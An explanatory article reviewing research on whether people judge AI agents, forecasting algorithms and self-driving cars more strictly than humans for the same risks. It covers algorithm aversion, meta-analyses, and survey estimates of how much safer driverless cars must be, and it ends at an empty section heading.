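# How people judge risks taken by AI agents compared with the same risks taken by humans

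## What does it mean to judge a machine's risk more strictly than a person's?

People sometimes judge a machine more strictly, or less strictly, than a person for the same risk, error or harm. This is a double standard if the difference depends only on whether a machine or a person was responsible. Researchers have studied such differences with drivers and self-driving cars, with human forecasters and forecasting models, and more recently with AI systems that act on their own.

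*How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), by César Hidalgo and colleagues, compares American participants' judgments of two cases that differ only in whether a person is driving the car. In the first, a driver who works for a supermarket chain swerves on a windy day to avoid a falling tree, loses control and badly injures a pedestrian on the sidewalk. In the second, a driverless car does the same. People who read about the driverless car rated the accident as more harmful and the action as less moral than people who read about the driver. They also liked the car less than the other group liked the driver, and fewer of them thought they would have done the same thing.

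An AI agent is a software system that takes actions towards a goal with little or no human input at each step. A driverless car is one example, and software that orders stock or answers customers for a company is another. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In the falling-tree cases, the supermarket chain is the principal of both the driver and the car.

### Five different measures

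"Stricter" can describe at least five judgements. Researchers get at them with different questions, and the answers need not agree.

| Measure | When people judge | The question, put to the falling-tree cases |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Before any harm | How often could accidents like this happen before you would call it too often? |
| Willingness to use | Before any harm | Would you ride in this car, or with this driver? |
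| Confidence after an error | After a mistake | Having seen this, would you still rely on the car, or on the driver? |
| Approval of the decision | With or without harm | Was it right to swerve? |
| Blame | After harm | Who or what is at fault for the pedestrian's injuries? |

One person could judge the same driverless car both leniently and strictly. If it swerved because a tree fell without warning, she might think that swerving was right whether a person or the car was steering, and not blame the car. She might still refuse to ride in one, and accept fewer accidents from driverless cars than from human drivers. Headlines that the public forgives self-driving cars and that the public rejects them would both describe her correctly.

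How much more strictly people judge a machine can depend on what they are asked. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 273 South Koreans, recruited at a university, to imagine a taxi ride. Some read about a human driver and others about a self-driving taxi, both described as being as safe as the average human driver. On a ten-point scale, acceptance of the trip's risk was 4.57 for the human driver and 4.01 for the self-driving taxi. Willingness to ride was 6.12 against 4.64, a gap more than twice as wide. Lower trust, rather than fear and dread, statistically accounted for the lower acceptance of risk, but fear and dread accounted for most of the lower willingness to ride. Persuading people that the risk is acceptable might therefore not be enough to make them willing to ride.

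Participants in that experiment had less trust in how the self-driving taxi drove, although the researchers had told them it was as safe as the average driver. Some may not have believed this. If so, the result combines doubt about the taxi's safety with a stricter standard for the same level of safety.

Hidalgo and colleagues found a sharper reversal in a case without injury. A family discovers that its human or robot cleaner has wiped the bathroom floor with an old national flag. Participants judged the human's action as more wrong and liked the human less than the robot, but they were more inclined to replace the robot with a person than the person with a robot.

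Algorithm aversion is the preference for a human's judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm does as well or better. Much of the research on it measures people's confidence after an error. *Trusting machines versus humans* (Hidalgo, 2021) summarises experiments in which people avoided a forecasting model more after they had seen it make mistakes.

Blame means a judgement that someone or something is at fault, which is different from having caused the harm or having to pay for it. Participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) rated the AI well above the human as a cause (73 against 60) but blamed the two about equally (65 against 62). The blame ratings are averages over three experimental conditions, and the difference between AI and human varied a great deal across them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a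 study of mock jurors, also distinguishes moral blame from financial responsibility, since a juror may fault one party but make another pay.

### How researchers measure these judgements

Much of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which people judge short written cases that differ only in the detail under test. *How Humans Judge Machines* draws on 5,904 people randomly assigned to human or machine cases, with about 150 to 200 judging each version of a case. Random assignment is the method's main strength because, if the groups are otherwise alike, a difference in their answers comes from whether the case says "driver" or "driverless car". The weakness is that participants have nothing at stake and may never have seen such a machine.

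Other researchers ask for a maximum tolerable rate of harm. They may ask how many times safer an activity would have to become, or show people a list of accident frequencies and ask which they could accept, as Liu and colleagues did for cars. These answers can show that people judge machines more strictly only if they are compared with answers about humans. Half of the South Koreans who answered Liu and colleagues' survey about human driving would accept about 1 road death a year per 100,000 people, when the actual figure was 8.5. Since people also consider ordinary traffic far too dangerous, a demand that driverless cars be much safer than ordinary traffic does not prove a double standard. The same limit applies to *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), a survey that found a gap between the accuracy people require of AI at work and at home, but did not compare AI with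 a person in the same role.

The remaining source of evidence is what people do, such as whether they take the ride, follow the advice or spend money to punish someone, and this often differs from what they say. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of empirical studies, distinguishes trust, an attitude that researchers measure by asking people, from reliance, a behaviour that they measure by watching them. It warns that subjective and objective measures do not always align. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025), participants held decision-makers more responsible for following an AI's advice than for following a human's, but punished them equally. Participants who punished and those who did not showed the same pattern in how they assigned responsibility, so a difference between the two groups does not explain the mismatch.

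But behaviour is an imperfect measure of attitude too. Someone may ride in a driverless taxi because it is cheap or because no other taxi came.

Each of these methods also involves choosing whether participants judge one case or both. Hidalgo's participants each judged only the driver or only the driverless car, a between-subjects design. In a within-subjects design, each participant judges both. The two designs can give different answers to the same question, mainly because people need something to compare a case with. A participant who reads only about the driverless car has to supply the comparison herself, and Hidalgo argues in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* that people tend to compare AI with perfection. A participant who reads only about the driver probably thinks of other drivers. Part of the gap between their ratings may therefore come from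 using different standards of comparison.

Having separate groups rate each option can also hide a difference. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested several kinds of AI decision aid and found no statistically significant difference between participants' ratings of two of them. Its explanation is that each person had used only one and had nothing to compare it with.

Participants who see both falling-tree cases, as in a within-subjects design, can tell that only the driver has changed. They may feel bound to give matching answers, or they may guess what the researchers are after and exaggerate. Hidalgo and colleagues used a between-subjects design, with separate groups, to keep one case from affecting judgements of another. Which design is better depends on whose judgement one wants to predict. Someone who reads a news story about a single driverless crash is like a between-subjects participant,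 whereas a regulator with accident figures for both kinds of car is closer to a within-subjects one. A between-subjects result can show that average ratings differ between groups, but not that any particular person holds a double standard.

### Acceptable risk before AI

The question of how much risk people will accept from a technology long predates the driverless car. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer it by examining the risks society already tolerates, a method called revealed preferences. The method assumes that trial and error has brought society to a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of established activities, so accident statistics show which trade-offs are acceptable. As Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein recount in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Starr concluded that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit.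 He also concluded that the public accepts risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that provide the same benefit.

The famous figure of 1,000 does not deserve much weight. When Otway and Cohen (1975) refitted Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences*, they found that risk rose as benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and to roughly the sixth power for involuntary ones. Because these exponents differ so much, the ratio between the two kinds of risk changes with the size of the benefit, and the curves cross. Otway and Cohen also excluded natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit, leaving only three points on the involuntary curve (motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power). They called any numerical ratio speculative but agreed that personal control and the chance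 to avoid exposure seem to matter.

Under Starr's assumption, a driverless car that is as safe as an ordinary car and at least as beneficial should be acceptable. Liu and colleagues point this out, but their participants' answers contradict it.

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked people directly how much risk they would accept, a method called expressed preferences. Their participants considered 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study with 75 Americans and nearly the same wording. Participants were told that the acceptable level of risk is the level at which more safety is no longer worth the sacrifices it requires, not zero. If they thought an activity was too risky, they said how many times safer it would have to be. Dividing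 the perceived risk by that number gives the acceptable risk. Motor vehicles had a perceived risk of 50 and would have to be 7.9 times safer, which gives an acceptable level of 6.3.

Participants in both studies also rated each hazard on nine characteristics, including how voluntary, new, controllable and deadly it was. The ratings cluster into two groups: dread, which covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and a second group for hazards that are new, delayed in their effects or poorly understood. Slovic and colleagues found that the more dread a hazard evokes, the riskier laypeople think it is and the more they want its risk reduced and regulated. Experts' judgements of risk follow expected annual deaths much more closely than laypeople's do.

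This older research is a better guide to which technologies will frighten people than to how much safety they will demand. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants ranked the 30 risks in much the same order as people had in 1978 (a correlation of 0.83), and dread counted for even more. But in 1978 people most wanted the activities that seemed riskiest to be made safer, and in the newer data that link was no longer statistically significant. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, 77, yet participants wanted almost no reduction in it. The sample was small, however.

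Self-driving cars are new, their passengers cannot steer, and a single software fault could affect a whole fleet at once. Some of people's strictness towards machines may therefore apply to any unfamiliar technology, and Liu and colleagues offer this as an explanation of their own results. In their taxi experiment, passengers steer neither the driverless taxi nor the human-driven one, so lack of control cannot explain much of the gap in judgments between them, but newness still could. To separate the effect of newness from a dislike of machines as such, researchers would have to compare the driverless car with something equally new that a person operates.

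People also interpret an accident differently when the technology is unfamiliar. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor caused no immediate deaths but shook the nuclear industry, and Slovic and colleagues proposed that people took it as a sign of possible future trouble. Similarly, a driverless car's crash may reveal something about every car that runs the same software, while a crash by one tired driver reveals little about other drivers.

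Risk appetite is how much chance of a bad outcome a decision-maker accepts in return for a better expected result. Fox-Glassman and Weber describe a simple model of it, which they call risk attitude. In the model, a risky option X is worth V(X) − bR(X) to a person, where V is the expected return, R is the risk and b is the weight the person puts on risk. A larger b means a smaller appetite. Suppose a company must choose between a cheap but unreliable supplier, with V = 100 and R = 40, and a safe one, with V = 50 and R = 0. If b = 1, the unreliable supplier is worth 60 and the company chooses it, but if b = 2, it is worth only 20 and the company chooses the safe one.

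If the company delegates the choice and uses b = 1 for a human buyer but b = 2 for an AI agent facing the same choice, it has a double standard. Another company might use b = 1 for both but estimate R at 60 when the agent decides, because the agent is new and its mistakes are hard to predict. The unreliable supplier is then worth 40, so this company also forbids the agent to choose it. The two refusals look the same to an outsider, but evidence that the agent is reliable could change only the second company's decision.

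## Do people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person?

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that participants became less willing to rely on a statistical model after watching it make forecasts, even when its forecasts had been better than their own. The model was good but imperfect, so anyone who watched it also saw it make mistakes. A company that doubts an AI agent's reliability may likewise become less willing to use it after seeing it do well, even though good performance should reassure the company.

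### What people did after seeing errors

In the first experiment, 361 people at a University of Pennsylvania laboratory acted as admissions officers for a business school. They read real applicants' details, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and forecast how well each applicant had gone on to do, as a percentile of the class. The researchers told them that the admissions office had a statistical model that also made these forecasts from the same information.

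The researchers then randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made forecasts for 15 applicants and learned the true result after each one. Another watched the model do this, and a third saw both their own results and the model's. The control group had no practice. Before forecasting ten more applicants, everyone chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all ten. Each forecast that counted earned them a dollar if it was within five percentiles of the true result.

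The model's forecasts earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for participants' own. But people who had watched the model make forecasts were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them.

The researchers repeated the experiment online with a different task, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers. People's errors on this task were nearly twice as large as the model's, but watching the model forecast still made them less likely to choose it. The result was the same in another version of the admissions task, where participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's.

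Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. The table compares the control group's ratings with those of the group that had watched only the forecaster being rated.

| Experiment | Confidence in the model | Confidence in the human |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, model or oneself | 3.04, falling to 2.49 | 2.70, falling to 2.47 |
| Airline passengers, model or oneself (larger study) | 3.75, falling to 3.34 | 2.92, falling to 2.78 |
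| Admissions, model or a stranger | 3.30, falling to 2.86 | 3.11, falling to 2.79 |

Confidence in the model fell further than confidence in the human every time, although the model made smaller errors. When participants judged themselves, their confidence fell too little to rule out chance. When they judged a stranger, it fell by 0.32 points, close to the 0.44-point fall for the model. People may therefore seem harsh towards the model partly because they are lenient towards themselves.

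People also started with higher expectations of the model. In the larger airline study, the control group expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got 6 right, and people got 2. People who had watched the model expected it to get 15 right, and people who had practised expected to get 8 right themselves. Both expectations were about half the control group's, which looks more like people correcting two overestimates than applying a double standard.

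The choices are harder to explain by a loss of confidence. Even after watching the model, participants were on average about as confident in it as in the human, yet most bet on the human. So did most of those who were equally confident in both. Dietvorst argues that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better than the human. Chicago Booth, the business school where he teaches, describes a study in which participants stuck with human forecasting even though they believed the algorithm would outperform them, having learned that it usually missed their performance goal. This is a fairly clear double standard, since they required the algorithm to meet a goal that they did not require the human to meet.

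*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports experiments in which the aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error became smaller, or the human's larger. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by the three researchers who ran the original experiments, reports that people will also use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

### When people prefer the algorithm

By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Participants estimated a quantity from a picture, forecast the popularity of songs, or forecast how attracted one person would be to another.

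Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved their estimates towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, hears advice of 140 and settles on 120 has moved halfway, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Dietvorst's participants had to tie every payment to one forecaster, so they could not give partial weight to each. Logg's participants also had not seen the algorithm make mistakes.

That last difference probably matters most. Dietvorst's control group, which had not seen the model's mistakes either, was more confident in the model than in human forecasts. The two sets of experiments are therefore compatible. People may start out with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors.

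People's preference for an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it would replace. Logg and colleagues found that the preference weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate rather than another adviser's. It also weakened among experienced forecasters, who relied on algorithmic advice less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. An AI agent that takes over part of a professional's job may meet both kinds of resistance.

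### Why a worse forecaster can be more attractive

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, offer an explanation that is more about how people respond to error than about machines. They propose that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, which means that each further unit of error bothers them less than the one before. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12. Someone who feels this way will give up some average accuracy for a better chance of being almost exactly right.

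Suppose, as an invented example, that an algorithm's sales forecasts are always off by 4 units, while a human forecaster is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, writes the penalty a person attaches to an error of size e as e^α. If α is 1, every unit of error counts equally. If α is below 1, each additional unit counts for less than the one before, and if α is above 1, it counts for more.

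| | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Error (two equally likely cases) | 4 or 4 | 0 or 10 |
| Average penalty if α = 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Average penalty if α = 2 | 16 | 50 |
| Average penalty if α = ½ | 2 | 1.58 |

The algorithm is better with α = 1 and far better with α = 2, the squared error that many statistical models minimise. With α = ½, the penalty is the square root of the error. The algorithm's penalty is then √4 = 2 every time, while the human's is either 0 or √10, which averages 1.58. The human is now more attractive despite having the larger average error. In this example, the preference switches when α falls below about 0.76.

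A person with α below 1 likes variance in accuracy. Dietvorst and Bharti found this preference across nine studies with 4,820 participants. In some of the studies, participants chose between two forecasting models with the same average performance. According to Chicago Booth, they preferred the model with the better chance of a near-perfect forecast, even though it was also more likely to be far off. No human forecaster was involved, so the preference cannot be a double standard. It usually favours people over algorithms because people's forecasts vary more, but it would also favour an erratic algorithm over a steady person.

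The theory also predicts that people will reject algorithms in domains with a lot of unavoidable uncertainty, where even the best possible algorithm will seldom be exactly right. When Dietvorst and Bharti made the forecasting task less predictable, participants became more likely to choose their own forecasts, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. They thought their own forecasts were more likely to be exactly right.

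In later work, Dietvorst found that people also want to be exactly right when they make their own forecasts. He told participants how many of the five petals on each of 35 flowers had spots, and asked them to predict the number for the next flower. The average was 3.2 and the most common number was 5. About 68% of participants predicted within half a petal of 5, though a guess of 4 would have been closer to the truth on average.

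Diminishing sensitivity cannot fully explain the 2015 experiments, in which seeing errors also put some people off for another reason. The airline participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, even after watching it. In the larger study, among participants who thought this, 63% of those who had not watched the model bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

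It is also unclear whether people who like variance in forecasts would accept it when they could be physically harmed. In these experiments, the most a participant could lose from a bad forecast was a small bonus. Chicago Booth's article suggests that people might delay adopting self-driving cars because they think human drivers are more likely to make a perfect decision, but this is a guess based on forecasting experiments. Someone who likes a bold sales forecast might still want a very steady driver.

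### The size of the effect across studies

Two large meta-analyses from 2025 pool experiments that compare reactions to AI and to humans. Both report results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average responses divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual responses vary. Here a negative d means that people favoured the human. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, a d of −0.21 is a gap of about 0.3 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. For a d of −0.50, the figure is 64%.

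*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found a small average preference for the human over the AI (d = −0.21). But the effects varied so much that, based on the paper's detailed results, a new experiment could plausibly produce a d anywhere from −1.20, a very strong preference for the human, to 0.78, a strong preference for the AI.

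Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to explain that variation using 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They argue that people prefer AI only if they see it as more capable than humans at the task and do not think the task calls for personal treatment. People preferred AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27) and preferred humans elsewhere (d = −0.50). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as a task where people favour AI, and therapy and job interviews as tasks where they resist it.

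Much of that −0.50 may not reflect a double standard, since it includes tasks at which people thought the AI was worse. Tasks where people saw the AI as more capable but wanted personal treatment are a better test of that. Qin and colleagues still found a d of −0.43 for these tasks after removing outliers, although they had only 27 effect sizes.

Zehnle and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison by separating studies according to how well the AI performed.

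| Studies in which | d |
|---|---|
| the AI performed worse than the human | −0.53 |
| the AI performed as well as the human | −0.23 |
| the AI performed better than the human | −0.11 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| the AI had extensive autonomy | −0.28 |
| the AI had limited autonomy | −0.05 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| the human was an expert | −0.27 |
| the human was not an expert | 0.01 (not distinguishable from zero) |

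The figure for equal performance, −0.23, is probably the best estimate here of a general double standard. It is modest, and it seems to shrink when the AI performs better. The contrast in autonomy matters more for AI agents, which are autonomous by definition. People showed little or no aversion to AI with limited autonomy. But these comparisons are between studies that also differed in their tasks and participants, so autonomy may not be the cause.

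The two meta-analyses seem to disagree about physical robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion towards AI that researchers labelled a robot, with a d of −0.83. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for tangible robots than for intangible algorithms. The −0.83 comes from only 13 of the 440 effect sizes, so a few unusual experiments could have produced it. The two analyses may also have covered different kinds of robots, since MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives restaurant service robots as an example of the tangible AI that people appreciated. I would not expect people to react the same way to a delivery robot and a surgical robot, and neither result justifies a general claim that a physical body makes people stricter or more lenient towards AI.

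Both papers found that people judge AI less favorably when they also judge a human. Zehnle and colleagues found a d of −0.38 when each participant judged both the AI and the human, and −0.19 when separate groups judged them. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation of AI with separate groups. This counts against the idea that people are hard on AI mainly because they see it alone and compare it with perfection. If that were the main cause, people should judge AI less harshly when they also see a fallible human, but on average they seem to judge it more harshly.

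People may show less aversion to algorithms in what they do than in what they say. In *Automated Versus Human Agents*, Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026) analysed 943 effect sizes on customers' responses to robots, chatbots and algorithms. Customers tended to rate automated agents less favourably than human staff, but their choices and purchases differed little between the two. Zehnle and colleagues also say that aversion shrinks as experiments become more realistic, but their separate comparisons give this only weak support. Aversion was smaller when researchers measured behaviour (−0.14 against −0.23) but slightly larger in field settings (−0.25 against −0.21), and neither difference was statistically significant.

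Aversion has also declined over time. Zehnle and colleagues' average was −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards. In the later period people judged AI about as competent as humans (0.02), but they still liked it less (−0.17) and were less inclined to choose it (−0.19). The newest articles in this analysis date from 2023, and those in Qin and colleagues' from 2022, so we can learn little from either about how people react to today's language models and the agents built on them.

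The decline also does not show that people have become more forgiving of a machine's mistakes, because most of these experiments compared attitudes to AI and humans without measuring how those attitudes changed after an error. Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in a model they had expected to be very good. If people now expect more of AI than they did in 2015, its errors could disappoint them more.

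## How much safer than a human driver must a self-driving car be?

The best-known answer is that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) derived this figure from a survey of 499 people in China, and Liu and colleagues later got a similar result in South Korea. An American study from the same period concluded that the car should be safer than about 79% of drivers. The two figures measure different things, and a manufacturer cannot use either to work out how far below today's accident rate its cars must get.

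### Where "four to five times" comes from

Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, and randomly assigned them to answer questions about either human-driven or self-driving cars. Both groups first read statistics on road injuries and deaths. The self-driving group also read that self-driving cars would provide daily transport in the future. Participants then rated risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The risks covered property damage, injury and death, each at eight frequencies. For deaths, these ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million.

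The researchers counted the last two ratings as acceptance, worked out what share of each group accepted each risk, and fitted a curve to the shares. For deaths in South Korea, where 549 people's answers counted, the curves are:

- human-driven cars: Y = −0.121 ln X − 0.891
- self-driving cars: Y = −0.096 ln X − 0.752

Here X is a person's yearly chance of dying on the road, and Y is the share of participants who accept that risk. The curves use the natural logarithm, ln, so each tenfold increase in risk lowers acceptance by a fixed amount, about 28 percentage points for human-driven cars and 22 for self-driving ones.

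Setting Y to 0.5 and solving for X gives the risk that half of the participants would accept. That risk is 1.0 death a year per 100,000 people for human driving and 0.22 for self-driving, a ratio of about 4.5. The ratio comes entirely from comparing the two groups, since no participant named it or compared the two kinds of car.

The ratio also depends on how many people have to accept the risk. The table gives the South Korean results for deaths.

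| Share who accept the risk | Human-driven (deaths a year per 100,000) | Self-driving (deaths a year per 100,000) | Ratio, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 0.086 | 0.0098 | 8.7 |

Liu and colleagues averaged the ratios for shares from 30% to 80%. The average for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For injuries it was 4.0 and 2.4, and for property damage it was 3.5 in both countries. "Four to five times" is therefore a rounded summary of the results for deaths, and people usually demanded a lower ratio for lesser harms.

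A fairly modest difference in attitude can produce ratios this large. At 1 death per 100,000, half of the South Koreans accepted the risk from human drivers, while the curve for self-driving cars gives about 35%, a gap of 15 percentage points. Making self-driving cars ten times as safe would raise acceptance by only 22 percentage points, so they have to become 4.6 times as safe to close the gap. In general, the ratio is e^(gap ÷ slope), which here is e^(0.147 ÷ 0.096). If participants had been twice as sensitive to the frequency of deaths, the same gap would have given a ratio of only about 2.

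Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle with very small numbers. Someone who hardly distinguishes 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million will give similar answers to both, which flattens the curve relating risk to acceptance and inflates the estimate of how many times safer a self-driving car must be. The finding that fewer people accept the same risk from a self-driving car is therefore more reliable than that estimate.

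### Safer than what people accept, or safer than today's roads?

The ratio compares two accepted risks, and both were far below the actual risk of driving.

| Country | Actual road deaths a year per 100,000 | Half would accept from human driving | Half would accept from self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 8.5 | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| China | 18.8 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Self-driving cars would have to be about 38 times as safe as current traffic, measured by actual deaths, for half of the South Korean participants to accept the risk, and 376 times as safe for half of the Chinese participants. Liu and colleagues suggest that people put up with more risk than they call acceptable because they need cars. They suggest that the public might tolerate self-driving cars that are four to five times as safe as human driving, but would broadly accept them only if they were dozens to hundreds of times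 safer than current traffic. They do not intend regulators to apply either threshold directly.

The two comparisons are easy to confuse. The Chinese survey started from the risk people would accept from human drivers, which was already far below the actual risk. A car four times as safe would cause 75% fewer deaths than that accepted level, but Claims Journal's *Self-Driving Cars Need to Reduce Traffic Deaths by at Least 75%* (2018) presented the result as a required cut in actual traffic deaths. If self-driving cars cut South Korea's actual death rate by a factor of 4.5, to 1.9 per 100,000, only about 29% of people would accept the risk, according to the fitted curve.

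The curve for human driving implies that only about 24% of people accept the current death rate, yet South Koreans still drive, so low stated acceptance need not mean rejection. Self-driving cars would reach the same 24% at about 3.2 deaths per 100,000, which is 2.7 times as safe as current traffic. If the aim is for self-driving cars to be as acceptable as ordinary traffic is now, 2.7 is a better estimate for South Korea than four to five. But this estimate relies on stated attitudes and comes from a part of the curve where few people accept either risk.

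The list of frequencies may also have influenced the answers. The death risk that half of the South Koreans accepted from human drivers, 1 in 100,000, is halfway along the list if each tenfold step counts equally. People who were unsure what to accept may have chosen a frequency near the middle. If so, a list of lower frequencies would have produced a lower figure. Both groups saw the same list, so this would have distorted the accepted death rates more than the difference between the groups.

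### What happens when the stated safety is equal

Before their South Korean taxi experiment, Liu and colleagues ran a similar one with 292 students at a Chinese university. On the same ten-point scale, students rated the acceptability of the trip's risk at 5.44 for a human driver and 4.71 for an equally safe self-driving car. The gap is small, as which vehicle a student read about explained only about 2% of the variation in the ratings.

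Fear differed much more, at 3.96 for the driver and 6.31 for the car, but as in South Korea, it did not explain the lower acceptance of risk. Lower trust accounted for an estimated 0.48 points of the 0.73-point gap in acceptance.

These estimates are based on correlations between answers that students gave in the same short questionnaire. A student who generally likes self-driving cars would probably rate both trust and acceptance highly, so the experiment does not prove that raising trust would make people accept more risk.

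To test their multiple more directly, the researchers asked another 120 South Koreans about a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe as the average driver. They compared the answers with those of 137 people who had been asked about a human-driven taxi in the first South Korean experiment. Acceptance of the risk was almost identical, at 4.61 for the self-driving taxi and 4.62 for the human-driven one. Willingness to ride was somewhat lower for the self-driving taxi (5.58 against 6.04), but the difference was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues took this as support for the claim that self-driving cars need to be four to five times as safe.

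The support is weak because a non-significant difference does not show that two groups are the same. The sample may be too small to reveal a difference. Judging by how much answers varied in the earlier experiment, the true gap in acceptance could be about half a point in either direction, nearly as large as the 0.56-point gap the researchers had found when the two taxis were equally safe.

The researchers also could not assign participants at random, because they reused a group from an earlier experiment. The new participants were about three years younger on average, and 31% had a driving licence, compared with 52% of the earlier group. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and licences, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

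The bigger problem is that they tested only one level of extra safety. People might have responded the same way to a taxi that was two or three times as safe. The result suggests that five times as safe may be enough for acceptance, but not that it is necessary.

### The American surveys

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 4,566 Americans for the minimum safety they would require before taking a ride. Some answered about a self-driving car and others about a human driver.

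The first of their three studies measured safety by the share of accidents avoided, so a car 10% safer than the average driver would avoid 10% of the accidents that average drivers have. Only 11% of participants would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average. Many also wanted a human driver to be much safer than average before they would ride. When the car and the human driver were both 50% safer, the difference in how many people would ride with each was too small to rule out chance. At 75% and 90% safer, significantly fewer people would ride in the car than with the human driver.

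This scale could not represent a driver who is worse than average, so the second study used percentiles. An answer of 75 meant the car or driver had to be safer than 75% of American drivers. In the third study, which also used percentiles, participants on average required self-driving cars to be at the 79th percentile and human drivers at the 68th.

The second study's question was confusing, however. It gave examples of cars that were 10% or 50% safer than the average human, but asked for an answer as a percentile. The top of the scale for cars was labelled "Only if it were 100% safe", although a car can be safer than every driver in the country and still crash. Some participants may have answered with the percentage of accidents avoided instead of a percentile. Shariff and colleagues suspected that people in the first study made the opposite mistake and treated the percentage of accidents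 avoided as a percentile.

A few participants were more lenient towards the self-driving car. In both national surveys, more people would ride in a self-driving car than with a human driver at the lowest safety levels on the scale. In the second, 19 people would accept a car that ranked among the very least safe drivers, but only one would accept such a human driver. The researchers guess that these were enthusiasts who would enjoy the ride whatever the safety record. The numbers are small, but the first riders of a new service may come from this group, and their willingness to ride would be weak evidence of what everyone else requires.

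### Comparing a multiple with a percentile

A car at the 79th percentile for safety would be safer than 79% of drivers, but how much safer depends on how widely drivers' crash risks vary. It would be barely safer than the median driver if all drivers had nearly the same risk, and it could be several times as safe if some were far more dangerous than others.

The next table shows this for three invented populations. In each, the logarithm of crash risk follows a bell curve, so a few drivers are much more dangerous than the rest.

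| How many times as safe the 84th-percentile driver is as the median driver | Car at the 79th percentile, compared with the median driver | Car at the 79th percentile, compared with a driver at the 68th |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.5 times as safe | 1.2 times as safe |
| 2.7 | 2.2 times as safe | 1.4 times as safe |
| 7.4 | 5.0 times as safe | 2.0 times as safe |

The last column is the closest to Liu and colleagues' ratio, because it compares the safety people demand of a car with the safety they demand of a human driver. Even in the population with the widest differences, the car has to be only twice as safe as the driver. The American results therefore seem to imply a much smaller double standard than the Asian ones.

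The percentile scale may understate how strict some people are, though, because someone who wants a car to be ten times as safe as the best driver can only answer 100, the same as someone who would be satisfied with the best driver. The two studies also asked different questions. Shariff and colleagues asked participants about choosing a ride for themselves, while Liu and colleagues asked them to judge a death rate for the whole population.

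The scale of accidents avoided is easier to convert into multiples. A car that avoids 75% of accidents is four times as safe, one that avoids 80% is five times as safe, and one that avoids 90% is ten times as safe. But these multiples are relative to the average driver's actual safety, while Liu and colleagues' multiple is relative to the risk that people would accept from human driving. So "80% safer" in the American survey and "five times as safe" in the Asian ones are still different requirements.

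Bing Huang, Sander van Cranenburgh and Caspar Chorus used another method and also found a smaller double standard, according to TU Delft. They asked people to choose between options and inferred from the choices how much weight people gave to a death caused by each kind of car. A death caused by a self-driving car counted for more, but the difference was considerably smaller than public debate and policy reports had suggested. The researchers attribute part of the difference to a reference-level effect, meaning that the weight people give to an additional death depends on how many deaths they start from. Self-driving cars have caused few deaths so far, so each new one carries more weight. That part of the difference might shrink as the cars become common, even if people's feelings about machines don't change.

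### Do people demand more because they overrate their own driving?

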